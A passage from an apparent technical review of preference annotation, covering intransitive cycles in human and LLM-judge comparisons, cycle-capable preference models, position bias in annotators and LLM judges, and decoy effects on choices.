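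When workers could also call two documents equivalent, only 75% of triples were transitive.

| Verdicts in the triple | Average number per query | Transitive |
|---|---|---|
| No ties | 47 | 98% |
| One tie | 108 | 90% |
| Two or three ties | 65 | 32% |
| All triples | 220 | 75% |

Hui and Berberich correctly conclude that transitivity doesn't hold among ties, but none of the failures in the 32% row is a cycle. If A ties with B and B ties with C, transitivity requires A to tie with C, so a triple with exactly two ties always fails. The 32% is the share of triples in that row in which all three pairs were tied. If ties had fallen at random at their overall rate, it would have been about 18%.

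Tversky's semiorder predicts such failures for people who ignore small differences, and a model with one score per document and a threshold for ties can reproduce them. Excluding triples with exactly two ties leaves about 11 failures per query, or 5% of all triples, which is close to the 4% for forced choices.

Amidei offers another explanation for the gap between 96% and 75%. Random answers are transitive in 75% of triples when ties are impossible, but in only 48% when workers choose at random among two winners and a tie, because 13 of the 27 possible patterns are transitive. The remedy is to correct for chance:

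K = (share transitive − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

For the crowd workers this gives 0.84 with forced choices and 0.52 with ties allowed, so the gap doesn't go away.

The proposal is purely theoretical and involves no annotators, but its warning about general criteria applies to most comparison tasks for language models, which ask about "overall quality". With so general a criterion, an annotator may judge one pair by grammar and the next by fluency. Amidei would not strictly count the resulting cycle as inconsistency, because the annotator has answered a slightly different question each time.

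### The missing figure for language-model responses

There appears to be no published figure for how often one annotator's choices among language-model responses form a cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but it reports cycle rates only for LLM judges. Most of the human preferences come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where an answer counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an answer posted earlier. This doesn't require any one person to have compared the two, so preferences derived this way can't reveal an individual's cycles, however many are collected.

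Evidence from elsewhere is consistent with a wide range of cycle rates. If the responses differ as clearly as the web pages did, the rate could be well under 1%. If they are close in quality and the annotator errs on a fifth of all pairs, those errors alone would produce a rate of 16%, and shifting criteria could raise it further.

### Cycles from LLM judges

Cycles are much easier to measure in LLM judges than in human annotators, because an LLM can compare every pair cheaply. Jahan and colleagues asked three judges to compare each pair of answers three times and took the majority verdict. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots' responses to a standard set of instructions, showing each pair in both orders. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents.

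| Study | Judge | Intransitive triples |
|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar (coherence) | Four models | 0.8% to 4.1% |

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for a small Llama-3 model.

Cycles were more common when the responses were close in quality. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4.0% when the three chatbots differed widely in strength and 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to the coin-tossing rate in every condition, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't tell the responses apart. In the summary experiment, the cycles were concentrated in a few documents. Each judge produced no cycles on at least half of the documents, but one judge produced them in 30% of the triples for its worst document.

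*ELSPR* (2025) gives the same explanation, that differences are too small to notice, and adds conflict between qualities. It describes a response, here called A, that is the most rigorous of three, moderately vivid and the least rich in detail. If B is the richest but the least vivid, and C is the most vivid but the least rigorous, a judge who picks whichever response is better on two of the three qualities will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with qualities in place of voters. *ELSPR* calls a consistent ranking infeasible in such cases, but a judge could produce one by giving each quality a score and a fixed weight.

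Judges whose comparisons contain fewer cycles aren't always more accurate. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, LLM judges that reasoned in writing before each comparison were more accurate than those that answered immediately, but their comparisons were less transitive.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked whether one noisy ordering could explain such results. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair within sets of 50 jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations or isotope half-lives. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models violated strong stochastic transitivity more than a single ordering with random noise would allow, even when the wording and presentation order stayed the same. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several internally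 consistent orderings, much as Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for people choosing between gambles.

The proposal works better for some models than for others. It doesn't explain the violations in 8 of the 28 combinations, because the fitted mixture there had only one ordering. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the mixture had about four orderings for half-lives, but that question has one right answer, so competing values are an unlikely cause.

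These rates don't apply to people. An LLM judge normally gets each pair as a new prompt, without its earlier answers, whereas Carterette's assessors kept seeing pages they had already judged. With randomness turned down, a model also tends to repeat its answer to the same prompt, so its cycles reflect systematic habits more than slips. One such habit is favoring the text in a particular position, which Xu and colleagues found to be an important cause of cycles but not the only one. Models don't share a common rate either, since Gemini-2.5 produced three times as many cycles as GPT-4o on the same kind of material. The judges in the table are also much less capable than the best current models.

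### Preference models that can represent cycles

Instead of scoring each response separately, a model can read both responses together and output the probability that one is preferred. Such a model can learn any pattern of preferences, but it has to process every pair separately, and its output may depend on which response comes first.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with their General Preference Model. It processes each response once, as a reward model does, but outputs a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version each response has two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the log odds of choosing A over B are

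s(A over B) = a(A) × b(B) − b(A) × a(B)

The logistic function then turns *s* into a probability. Swapping A and B only changes the sign of *s*, so the order of presentation can't matter. If every response has b = 1, the formula reduces to a(A) − a(B), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

To get a cycle, place three responses at equal distances around a circle: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). Then s is 0.87 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, and the model predicts each of these choices with a probability of 70%. Larger versions use several pairs of numbers and add up their contributions, with weights that depend on the prompt. In general form,

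s(A over B) = ⟨R v(A), v(B)⟩

where v is a response's list of numbers, R turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), and the angle brackets stand for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. With enough numbers per response, the formula can reproduce any set of log odds between responses, circular or not.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four sets of cycles that they had constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings. In one set, honesty decided the first comparison, truthfulness the second and helpfulness the third. The model predicted every choice correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. No ranking can get more than two of the three choices in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the maximum for a model that gives each response a single score. The test shows that the model can represent cycles, but it does not show that any annotator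 makes cyclic choices.

The General Preference Model also scored higher on RewardBench, with 82.3% against 74.9% when both models started from a small language model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with a larger one. Each RewardBench item compares only two responses, which can't form a cycle, so the gain must come at least partly from something other than modelling cycles, perhaps just the extra flexibility. When Zhang and colleagues used the small preference models to train a chatbot, the new design raised its win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 42.1% to 45.6% after three rounds. But the responses also became longer, and after a correction for length the win rate was lower, at 36.1% against 40.0%.

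A successor from 2026 addresses a weakness in this design. Suppose three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. A General Preference Model of fixed size can't always represent both facts at once. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore add an ordinary score *r* to the circular term:

s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + ⟨R v(A), v(B)⟩

If the fourth response has a high enough *r*, it wins regardless of the circular term. On artificial data with exactly this structure, the hybrid learned faster than the General Preference Model and ended up more accurate.

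On real test data the gains were small. RewardBench 2 asks a model to find the best of several responses.

| Starting model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model (best version) | Hybrid (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

With the larger starting model, the General Preference Model had no advantage over single scores. The hybrid's lead of 0.9 points is not much bigger than the differences between its own variants. Removing a constraint that the design is supposed to need raised one version's result by 0.6 points. Huang and colleagues also trained a chatbot that won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9% for one trained with Bradley-Terry scores, but the two runs also differed in training method.

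The size of the circular term also does not measure how circular people's preferences are. The term is purely circular only if the numbers in *v* average zero, and in a trained model they averaged about 0.13 and −0.51, so the term included some of the ordinary ranking.

### Individual cycles or group cycles

Both papers motivate their models by citing Tversky, who studied individuals choosing between gambles under conditions meant to produce cycles. No comparable finding exists for single annotators of language-model responses, and the trained judges of web pages produced almost no cycles for such models to represent.

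Even when an annotator's choices contain cycles, a single score per response may lose little information. In the example with five responses, three of the ten triples were circular, but the order A, B, C, D, E still predicted nine of the ten choices. Gupta and Kumar tried replacing win counts with the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices, and it agreed with human rankings no better overall. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that preferences are often intransitive but keeps the Bradley-Terry model. It attributes cycles to near ties, to subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and to groups of annotators who disagree. It directs extra labelling to the comparisons that a single score fits badly, and corrects or down-weights labels that contradict a trusted reward model.

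The case for expecting cycles is stronger in theory for a group's combined judgements, because annotators who are each consistent can still produce a cycle when they disagree. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, call aggregated human judgements "routinely intransitive", though one of the works they cite for this is Tversky's study of individuals. Hui and Berberich's crowd produced cycles in only 4% of triples, but the workers had fairly clear guidance about what to look for. Contested political or moral questions might well produce more cycles.

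Whether a developer should want a preference model to reproduce group cycles depends on what the model's probabilities mean. Formenti and colleagues distinguish the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A from the probability that one decision maker assigns to preferring A, and argue that the second is the right target. If the model targets one decision maker, a cycle that exists only in the group's combined judgements is an artefact of pooling, and only individual cycles could justify a model that represents cycles. If it targets a randomly chosen annotator, a group cycle is a real feature of the population, but the General Preference Model doesn't show who disagrees with whom.

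A mixture of Bradley-Terry models, the kind that Chawla and colleagues fitted, keeps that information. It assumes several types of judge, each with one score per response, and averages their choice probabilities:

P(A over B) = π₁P₁(A over B) + π₂P₂(A over B) + …

Each π is the share of judgements that come from one type. The pooled choices can be circular even if every type is transitive. The mixture needed the equivalent of about 2.6 orderings to fit human answers to the moral dilemmas, which came from many people. If disagreement is the main source of cycles, the mixture is the more natural model, because a developer can see the separate orderings and decide whose to follow. A model with a circular term would be better if single annotators were found to repeat the same cycle among the same responses, as a few of Birnbaum and Gutierrez's participants did with gambles.

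## Position on the screen and order in the session

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the share who chose each pair, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. If position made no difference, shares this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Asking annotators is therefore a poor way to find out whether position affects their choices.

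However, the result may not carry over to choices between two options. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people shop around and hold off on choosing what they see first. Suppose a shopper looks at four identical pairs of stockings from left to right, compares each with her favourite so far, and picks between the two at random. The last pair is chosen half the time, the third a quarter, and the first two an eighth each. These proportions are close to those among the passersby, even though no single comparison favours either side. With only two pairs, the same process gives each a 50% chance.

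Nakajima and colleagues found a small effect with two options. Where supermarkets stocked identical products in two adjacent rows, shoppers took 738 items (54%) from the right and 620 from the left. But this may depend more on how shoppers reach than on how they judge. In an earlier experiment in a mock shop, people picking with their right hand took 62% of items from the rightmost of four rows, and those using their left hand took 63% from the leftmost. Annotators don't reach for responses, but they have to read one before the other.

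### Which response wins more often

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. In the rest, their average preference rounded to zero. The dataset had about 9,100 tasks at that stage, so the 5.1-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The response that annotators read later may make a stronger impression, or stronger models may have written Response 2 more often. The helpfulness ratings show a similar gap, with annotators rating Response 2 higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 higher in 33.9%. A real difference in quality would produce such a gap, but position could also have affected the ratings, because annotators rated the responses one after the other.

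The strength of the preferences offers a further clue:

| Strength of preference | Response 1 preferred | Response 2 preferred | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 14.8% | 18.5% | 1.25 |
| Better or much better | 21.7% | 23.1% | 1.06 |
| All | 36.5% | 41.6% | 1.14 |

Most of Response 2's lead comes from close calls, where a small influence such as position could most easily decide the choice. If the lead arose only because stronger models wrote Response 2 more often, it should be at least as large among the clear preferences, because a stronger model also wins more comparisons clearly. A position effect therefore probably explains at least part of the lead. These figures are rounded averages across three annotators, and averaging can exaggerate a slight tendency that all three share, so the effect in one annotator's choices may be smaller.

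### The same pair in both orders

Showing an annotator the same pair in both orders removes the doubt about which model wrote which response. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) did this in *PARIKSHA*, a study of 30 language models in ten Indian languages. Annotators read two responses on a smartphone, chose one or called a tie, and explained their choice aloud. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the responses swapped, and the verdict stayed the same over 90% of the time on average. The two positions also won about equally often overall. The researchers conclude that there was very little position bias.

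That is much higher than the 68% retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where the order stayed the same. The models ranged from weak to very strong, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. The figure may also describe majority verdicts, since three annotators judged every pair and the study used the majority vote. Suppose three annotators have the same usual choice on a pair, and each makes it 86% of the time. Their majority verdict would match on 90% of repeats, but each annotator would repeat her own choice only 76% of the time. If the published figure describes majorities, it could therefore considerably overstate how consistent individual annotators are.

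Memory could also inflate the figure. In *FiRE*, a study of machine translation, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges for position effects but decided not to test their human annotators, because people might remember a pair, or their earlier judgement of it, when it came back in reverse order. An annotator who remembers preferring the answer with the joke can look for the joke again, and her choices will then look consistent even if position influenced the first one.

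The stable similarity ratings in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* may also reflect memory. The eight annotators gave the same overall similarity rating in 16 of 24 reversed pairs, and no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. But as few as 12 other items separated a pair from its repeat. The annotators took about an hour to complete two rounds of some 41 items each, so 12 items took only about nine minutes, and they could easily have remembered the pairs. Rating similarity also doesn't involve picking a winner, so position can't favour one side of the pair over the other.

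Some researchers have studied the effect of position without repeating any judgments. In August 2009 Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, stopped listing answers with tied scores from oldest to newest and began listing them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it always came first than when the order was random. The advantage of coming first grew with the number of answers. An earlier study of the same change, which apparently pooled all the data, found no significant effect.

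This effect is in the opposite direction to the one in HelpSteer2-Preference. Readers of a long page may stop before they reach the last answer, whereas an annotator comparing two responses is supposed to read both. The finding matters most for preference datasets built from readers' votes, including much of LFQA-HP-1M.

### A position term for the Bradley-Terry model

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no place for position, but one extra number is enough to add it:

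P(second response chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(second) − s(first) + b)))

If *b* is positive, the annotator tends to choose the second response, and if it is negative, the first. If the two responses have equal scores, *b* is the log odds of choosing the second.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the odds in favour of Response 2 were 41.6 to 36.5, or 1.14 to 1. The logarithm of 1.14 is 0.13, which is the estimate of *b* if the whole gap is due to position and the responses in each pair are equally good. If the responses typically differed by two points, *b* would have to be about 0.31 to produce the same gap, because position rarely changes the choice between clearly unequal responses.

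Suppose response A scores one point higher than B, and *b* is 0.13. The annotator picks A 75.6% of the time when it comes second and 70.5% when it comes first. If the order is random, she picks A 73.0% of the time. Without the position effect, the figure would be 73.1%, so random ordering removes almost all the error.

It works less well when the position effect is strong:

| Position term *b* | A chosen when second | A chosen when first | Average over both orders | Score gap implied by the average |
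|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 0.45 |

With random ordering, A still comes out ahead in every row, but a strong position effect makes the responses look closer in quality than they are. Including *b* in the model corrects this.

Fitting *b* takes little extra work. *VisionArena* (2024), which ranks models that can interpret images, fits its scores by logistic regression with no constant term, coding the model shown first in each comparison as +1 and the model shown second as −1. An added constant would measure the tendency to choose the response shown first, which is *b* with the sign reversed. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on a French chatbot site, adds terms for differences in formatting and other features of presentation in much the same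 way.

When an annotator sees pairs in both orders, the pairs on which her answer changes give another estimate of *b*. On some of these pairs she chose the response in the second position both times, and on the others she chose the response in the first position both times. If her two choices on each pair are independent, the expected number of second-position pairs is e^(2b) times the expected number of first-position pairs, whatever the quality of the responses.

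This ratio is more informative than the agreement rate. In the example with a one-point gap and *b* at 0.13, swapping the order barely changes how often the annotator makes the same choice twice, from 60.7% of the time to 60.5%. But with the order swapped, she twice chooses whichever response is second on 22.3% of pairs, and twice chooses whichever is first on 17.2%. An annotator can therefore have a small position effect despite a high agreement rate, or a low agreement rate without any position effect.

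The same calculation on Birnbaum and Gutierrez's gamble data gives a *b* of 0.32, based on 61 people who picked the gamble in the second position both times and 32 who picked the one in the first position both times. This is more than twice the estimate from HelpSteer2-Preference, but it comes from a single choice, which Birnbaum and Gutierrez highlighted because the pattern was noticeable.

### When random order is not enough

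Random ordering can't help a developer who has already collected comparisons in a fixed order. Suppose the old model's response always came first and the new model's second. With *b* at 0.13, the new model would win 53% of comparisons even if the two models were equally good. The Bradley-Terry model can't separate this position effect from a real improvement, because every comparison depends on the same sum of *b* and the difference in quality.

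Even a small position effect can change which response an annotator usually picks when the two are close in quality. If A is only 0.1 points better than B, an annotator with a *b* of 0.13 picks A 55.7% of the time when it comes second but 49.3% when it comes first.

Random ordering balances this out only over many judgements, and most pairs get very few. If the software picks one order for each pair and shows it to all three annotators, the effect doesn't balance out within that pair. Even if it picks an order separately for each annotator, all three will see the same one a quarter of the time. The errors still tend to cancel across a large dataset, but to balance them within an individual pair, the developer needs judgements in both orders. This is why researchers counterbalance order in their studies.

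Measuring one annotator's position effect also takes a lot of data. She would have to judge more than 900 evenly matched pairs before a *b* of 0.13 could be distinguished from an even split. Pooling annotators gives an estimate sooner, but only of the average effect. If half the team favours the first response and half favours the second, each position will win about half the time even though every annotator has a position effect.

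Discarding the more suspect choices doesn't solve the problem either. *Copilot Arena* (2025) shows programmers two suggested code completions, one above the other. They press Tab to accept the top one and Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. The top one therefore takes less effort to read and accept, so the system randomises the order.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) goes further and keeps only the cases where the programmer accepted the second completion, since people may accept the first without looking at the other. This is a sensible way to find considered choices, but it can distort how often one completion beats another. Suppose A is better than B by one point on a log-odds scale, and programmers favour the first completion by one point. Without the position effect, A would win 73% of the time. With the effect and a random order, A wins 69% of all votes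 but 81% of the votes for the second completion. The filter also leaves the preferred completion second in every pair, so an LLM judge that favours the second response will look more accurate than it is unless the researchers reshuffle the order within each pair.

### Earlier pairs in the session

An annotator may judge dozens of pairs in a sitting, and the earlier pairs can change how she judges the later ones. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky described one such effect, which they called background contrast. In their experiments with consumer goods, people who had just seen extra quality offered at a low price were less willing to pay a moderate price for it, and people who had just seen it offered at a high price were more willing.

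The equivalent for text would be a trade-off between length and content. Suppose one response contains two more useful facts than the other but is 100 words longer. If the annotator has just judged pairs in which 100 extra words added five useful facts, two may seem too few to justify the length, and she picks the shorter response. If 100 extra words added only one useful fact in the earlier pairs, two may seem like enough, and she picks the longer response, even though the two responses and their positions on the screen are the same.

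Comparisons have an advantage over ratings when an annotator becomes harsher or more lenient. If a run of excellent responses makes her stricter, she may think less of both responses in the next pair, but the difference between them stays the same. Background contrast is harder to avoid because it changes how much one quality counts relative to another.

There appears to be no published experiment on background contrast in comparisons of language-model responses. The evidence from text annotation mostly concerns ratings, which also change when an annotator becomes stricter or more lenient overall. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator who scored texts for subjectivity noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones lower than they otherwise might have. The study cites similar order effects in ratings of emotional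 intensity, product reviews and hate speech.

One annotator's impression is weak evidence. Nisbett and Wilson found that people missed real influences on their judgements and reported influences that had no measurable effect. But if the annotator was right, carry-over would also explain some of the disagreement between annotators, because each saw the texts in a different random order. Random ordering keeps carry-over from influencing the whole team in the same direction, but the pairs an annotator has already seen can still influence that annotator's later judgements.

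Fatigue could also change an annotator's choices over a session. Among people who wrote questions about passages of text, *Cascading Biases* (2022) correlated five measures of shortcuts, such as spending little time or copying from the passage, with the number of examples each person had already completed. The average correlations were between −0.09 and 0.02, so the annotators did not, on average, take noticeably more shortcuts as they went on. Opposite trends could have cancelled in the average, with some people becoming more careless and others improving with practice. An annotator's standards can also change while she keeps working carefully. The clearest evidence that individuals' choices drift still comes from the Illinois students' choices among gambles.

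### Position effects in LLM judges

An LLM judge that gets each pair in a new prompt can't be influenced by earlier pairs, so researchers can test it in both orders without worrying that it remembers the pair. But its position effects are often much larger than the small gap in HelpSteer2-Preference. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) kept only 64.8% of their verdicts when the responses were swapped. On average, they chose whichever response came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%, which corresponds to a *b* of about −0.64. Other judges favour the second response. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time on pairs where people's choices were evenly split. Among the older models in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the rate of choosing the first text ranged from 11%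 to 92%. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that position mattered more when two models were close in performance. But Gao and colleagues found that judges were not consistently more sensitive to order on translations that divided human annotators. Stronger models do better, though position still affects them. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sound experimental design and a copy with a deliberate flaw, after removing items that some models found easy. The best two, Fable 5 and Opus 5, were right 86% to 88% of the time in a single order but only 78% to 79% of the time in both, so swapping the designs changed their answer on about one item in six. Swapping changed the older Opus 4.6's answer on nearly half of the items.

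## Decoys: how a third option changes the choice between two

Moving two responses around on the screen can change which one an annotator picks, and so can adding a third option, even one that almost nobody chooses. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) first clearly demonstrated the effect of a third option in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, with an experiment on choices among beers, cars and other consumer products.

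### The attraction effect

Huber and colleagues described each product with two numbers. One set of beers looked like this:

| Role | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The target is cheaper and the competitor is better, so a person could reasonably choose either. The third beer costs the same as the target and is worse, so nobody has a reason to prefer it to the target. But it isn't clearly worse than the competitor, because it is cheaper. A decoy is an added option that is clearly worse than one of the original two but not the other. The attraction effect is a rise in the target's share of choices when the decoy is present.

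The roles depend only on the decoy. With a third beer at $3.00 and a quality of 70, the $2.60 beer becomes the target.

Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. In comparisons between groups, a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9 percentage points. The increase was 16 points for televisions but only 2 for lotteries. Students chose the decoy itself about 2% of the time.

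The effect looks smaller within one person. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. When the decoy was removed, students switched from the target to the competitor 69 times and from the competitor to the target 40 times. Random switches should go equally often in both directions, so the decoy accounts for the surplus of about 29 switches, or 5% of the choices. Ordinary inconsistency probably accounts for the other 80. Huber and colleagues suspected that some students simply repeated their earlier choices, which would hide part of the effect.

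### Why this breaks regularity

Regularity is a weaker requirement than independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It allows the ratio between two options' shares to change when a third is added, but adding an option must never increase the probability of choosing one of the others. Suppose a person picks A 60% of the time and B 40% when they are the only options, and picks C 20% of the time once it is added. IIA requires A to fall to 48% and B to 32%, while regularity requires only that A stay at or below 60% and B at or below 40%.

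| A | B | C | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 32% | 20% | holds | holds |
| 58% | 22% | 20% | fails | holds |
| 65% | 15% | 20% | fails | fails |

By 1982 psychologists knew that IIA often fails, because a new option tends to take most of its choices from the options it resembles (the similarity effect), but no test had shown a violation of regularity. The attraction effect does violate regularity. It also works in the opposite direction to the similarity effect, since the decoy helps the option it resembles most.

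A person whose ranking of the options keeps changing would still satisfy regularity. Whenever she ranks A first among A, B and C, she also ranks A above B, so removing C can't make her pick A less often. A mixture of transitive rankings could explain many of the cycles among Tversky's gambles, but it can't explain why adding a decoy would make her pick the target more often, unless the decoy changes how often she holds each ranking.

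### The compromise effect

A third option can also shift choices without being worse overall than either of the other two. Suppose one hotel costs $80 a night with a rating of 6 out of 10, and another costs $120 with a rating of 7.5. Adding a third hotel at $160 with a rating of 9 makes the $120 hotel the middle option. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) predicted that the middle option would gain share relative to the option at the other end, here the $80 hotel, and found that brands tended to gain share when they became the middle option.

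The $160 hotel will also take some guests from the $120 hotel, which is closest to it. The $120 hotel's share can therefore rise relative to the $80 hotel's even as it falls overall. In that case the compromise effect violates IIA but not regularity.

### Reasons, weights and easy comparisons

Simonson's explanation for both effects is that people who can't decide look for a choice they can defend. Someone torn between the two beers may not know how much she values quality, but she can defend choosing the target by pointing out that it beats the decoy, which is true whatever her listener's tastes. A middle option is also easy to defend if she doesn't know which attribute matters more. Simonson therefore expected both effects to be stronger among people who thought they would have to justify their choices to others, and found that they were. If this also holds for text, asking for a written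 explanation, as the HelpSteer3-Preference task does, could make annotators who see three responses more susceptible to decoys.

Another explanation is that the decoy changes how much each attribute counts. In the beer example, quality runs from 50 to 70 without the decoy and from 40 to 70 with it, so the competitor's 20-point advantage may look smaller. If so, a decoy with a quality of 30 should work even better. Huber and colleagues tried both kinds of decoy, and each raised the target's share by about 13 points. They also tried decoys like a $2.20 beer with a quality of 50, whose price falls between the other two and might make the difference between them look larger. Those decoys added only 4 points, which could have been chance. Changes in weight may contribute to the effect, but they don't explain these results.

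People may also take the presence of two similar products as a sign that such products are popular. *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect* (Mishra, Umesh and Stem, 1993) found support for this idea with beer, cars and televisions. The size of the effect also depended on how similar people thought the decoy and target were and how meaningful they found the information.

The explanation most relevant to pairwise comparison is that a decoy makes one comparison easy. In *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, Ariely and Wallsten (1995) argue that people look for an option that dominates another because it simplifies the task. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) models a similar idea as a tally. A person compares every pair, gives a point to each clear winner and none when she can't tell, then picks the option with the most points.

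| Comparison | Decoy hard to compare with competitor | Decoy clearly worse than both |
|---|---|---|
| Target or competitor | no point | no point |
| Target or decoy | target | target |
| Competitor or decoy | no point | competitor |
| Total | target 1, competitor 0 | target 1, competitor 1 |

On this account it isn't enough for the decoy to be bad. The target has to beat it more obviously than the competitor does.

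The 2025 experiments tested this with shapes. Students had to pick the rectangle with the larger area from a pair, or the star-like shape that would need less extra sand to fill out into a square. They were more accurate when comparing the target with the decoy than when comparing the competitor with the decoy. The difference was about 18 percentage points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles, so the tally predicts a stronger attraction effect with stars.

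Students saw three shapes at once, arranged in a triangle. With stars, they chose the target in 53.7% of the cases where they picked one of the two main shapes. With rectangles, there was no overall effect. Each of the 42 students in the star experiment made 144 such choices, and their individual target shares had a standard deviation of 5.0 points. Chance alone would produce at least 4.2, so the result looks like a small tendency shared by most students rather than a strong effect in a few.

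### When the numbers disappear

Most demonstrations of the attraction effect have used tables of numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with more realistic options, in which people could see, taste or read about at least one of the attributes. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid. Some also tasted grape Kool-Aid at half strength, which should have made the normal grape more attractive. Instead, the share who chose normal grape fell from 53% to 39%.

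None of the 19 studies produced a significant attraction effect, and in 14 of them the target's share fell. The share fell partly because some people chose the decoy, as many as 13% in two of the studies. But even when those people are excluded, the target lost share to the competitor in about two-thirds of the studies.

Frederick and colleagues then kept the options the same and changed only how they presented one attribute, the chance of winning or the quality of the product. The other attribute, the prize or the price, was always a number.

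| Options | How people learned the other attribute | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first study | Number | 14% | 28% |
| | Shaded disc | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, second study | Number | 21% | 37% |
| | Shaded disc | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Number | 33% | 57% |
| | Picture | 53% | 35% |
| Orange juice | Number | 26% | 56% |
| | Number and description | 14% | 26% |
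| | Description only | 26% | 22% |

The orange juice experiment is the closest of these to a comparison of texts. Each description was a single phrase, and the decoy's was "Distinct processed-orange character with slight flavor of fermented oranges". People clearly understood that this was bad, since only 4% chose it, but the decoy didn't help the target unless a quality score accompanied the description. Frederick and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may also have suggested different levels of quality from the scores, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the scores.

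They suggest that numbers might matter because people can use them to work out how much each extra unit of quality costs, which nobody can do for the flavour of orange juice. Suppose one car does 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, a second does 35 and costs $35,000, and a third does 36 and costs $42,000. An extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 between the first car and the second, but $7,000 between the second and the third, so the third car makes the second look like a bargain. An earlier choice can create the same contrast, but here the worse rate comes from an option in the current choice.

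With Tversky's gambles, cycles were if anything slightly more common when people saw discs instead of numbers. Material without numbers may therefore be more prone to cycles but less prone to decoy effects, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the other.

Earlier decoy effects found with words and objects also replicated poorly. In 1998, Sankar Sen reported that adding a decoy raised the share of people choosing a restaurant with good food and a bad atmosphere from 38% to 61%. His sample was small, and the 61% excluded 18 people who had chosen the decoy. Frederick and colleagues tried a similar task with 199 people and found shares of 47% without the decoy and 49% with it.

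Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024) reports that Yang and Lynn tested 91 scenarios in 2014 and found a significant effect in 24% of those that used only numbers and 4% of those that used pictures or words. The 4% is about two scenarios out of 54, no more than chance would produce. In 2021 Trendl, Stewart and Mullett asked people to choose among films by title, and the decoy had an effect of almost exactly zero.

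### Did people notice the dominance?

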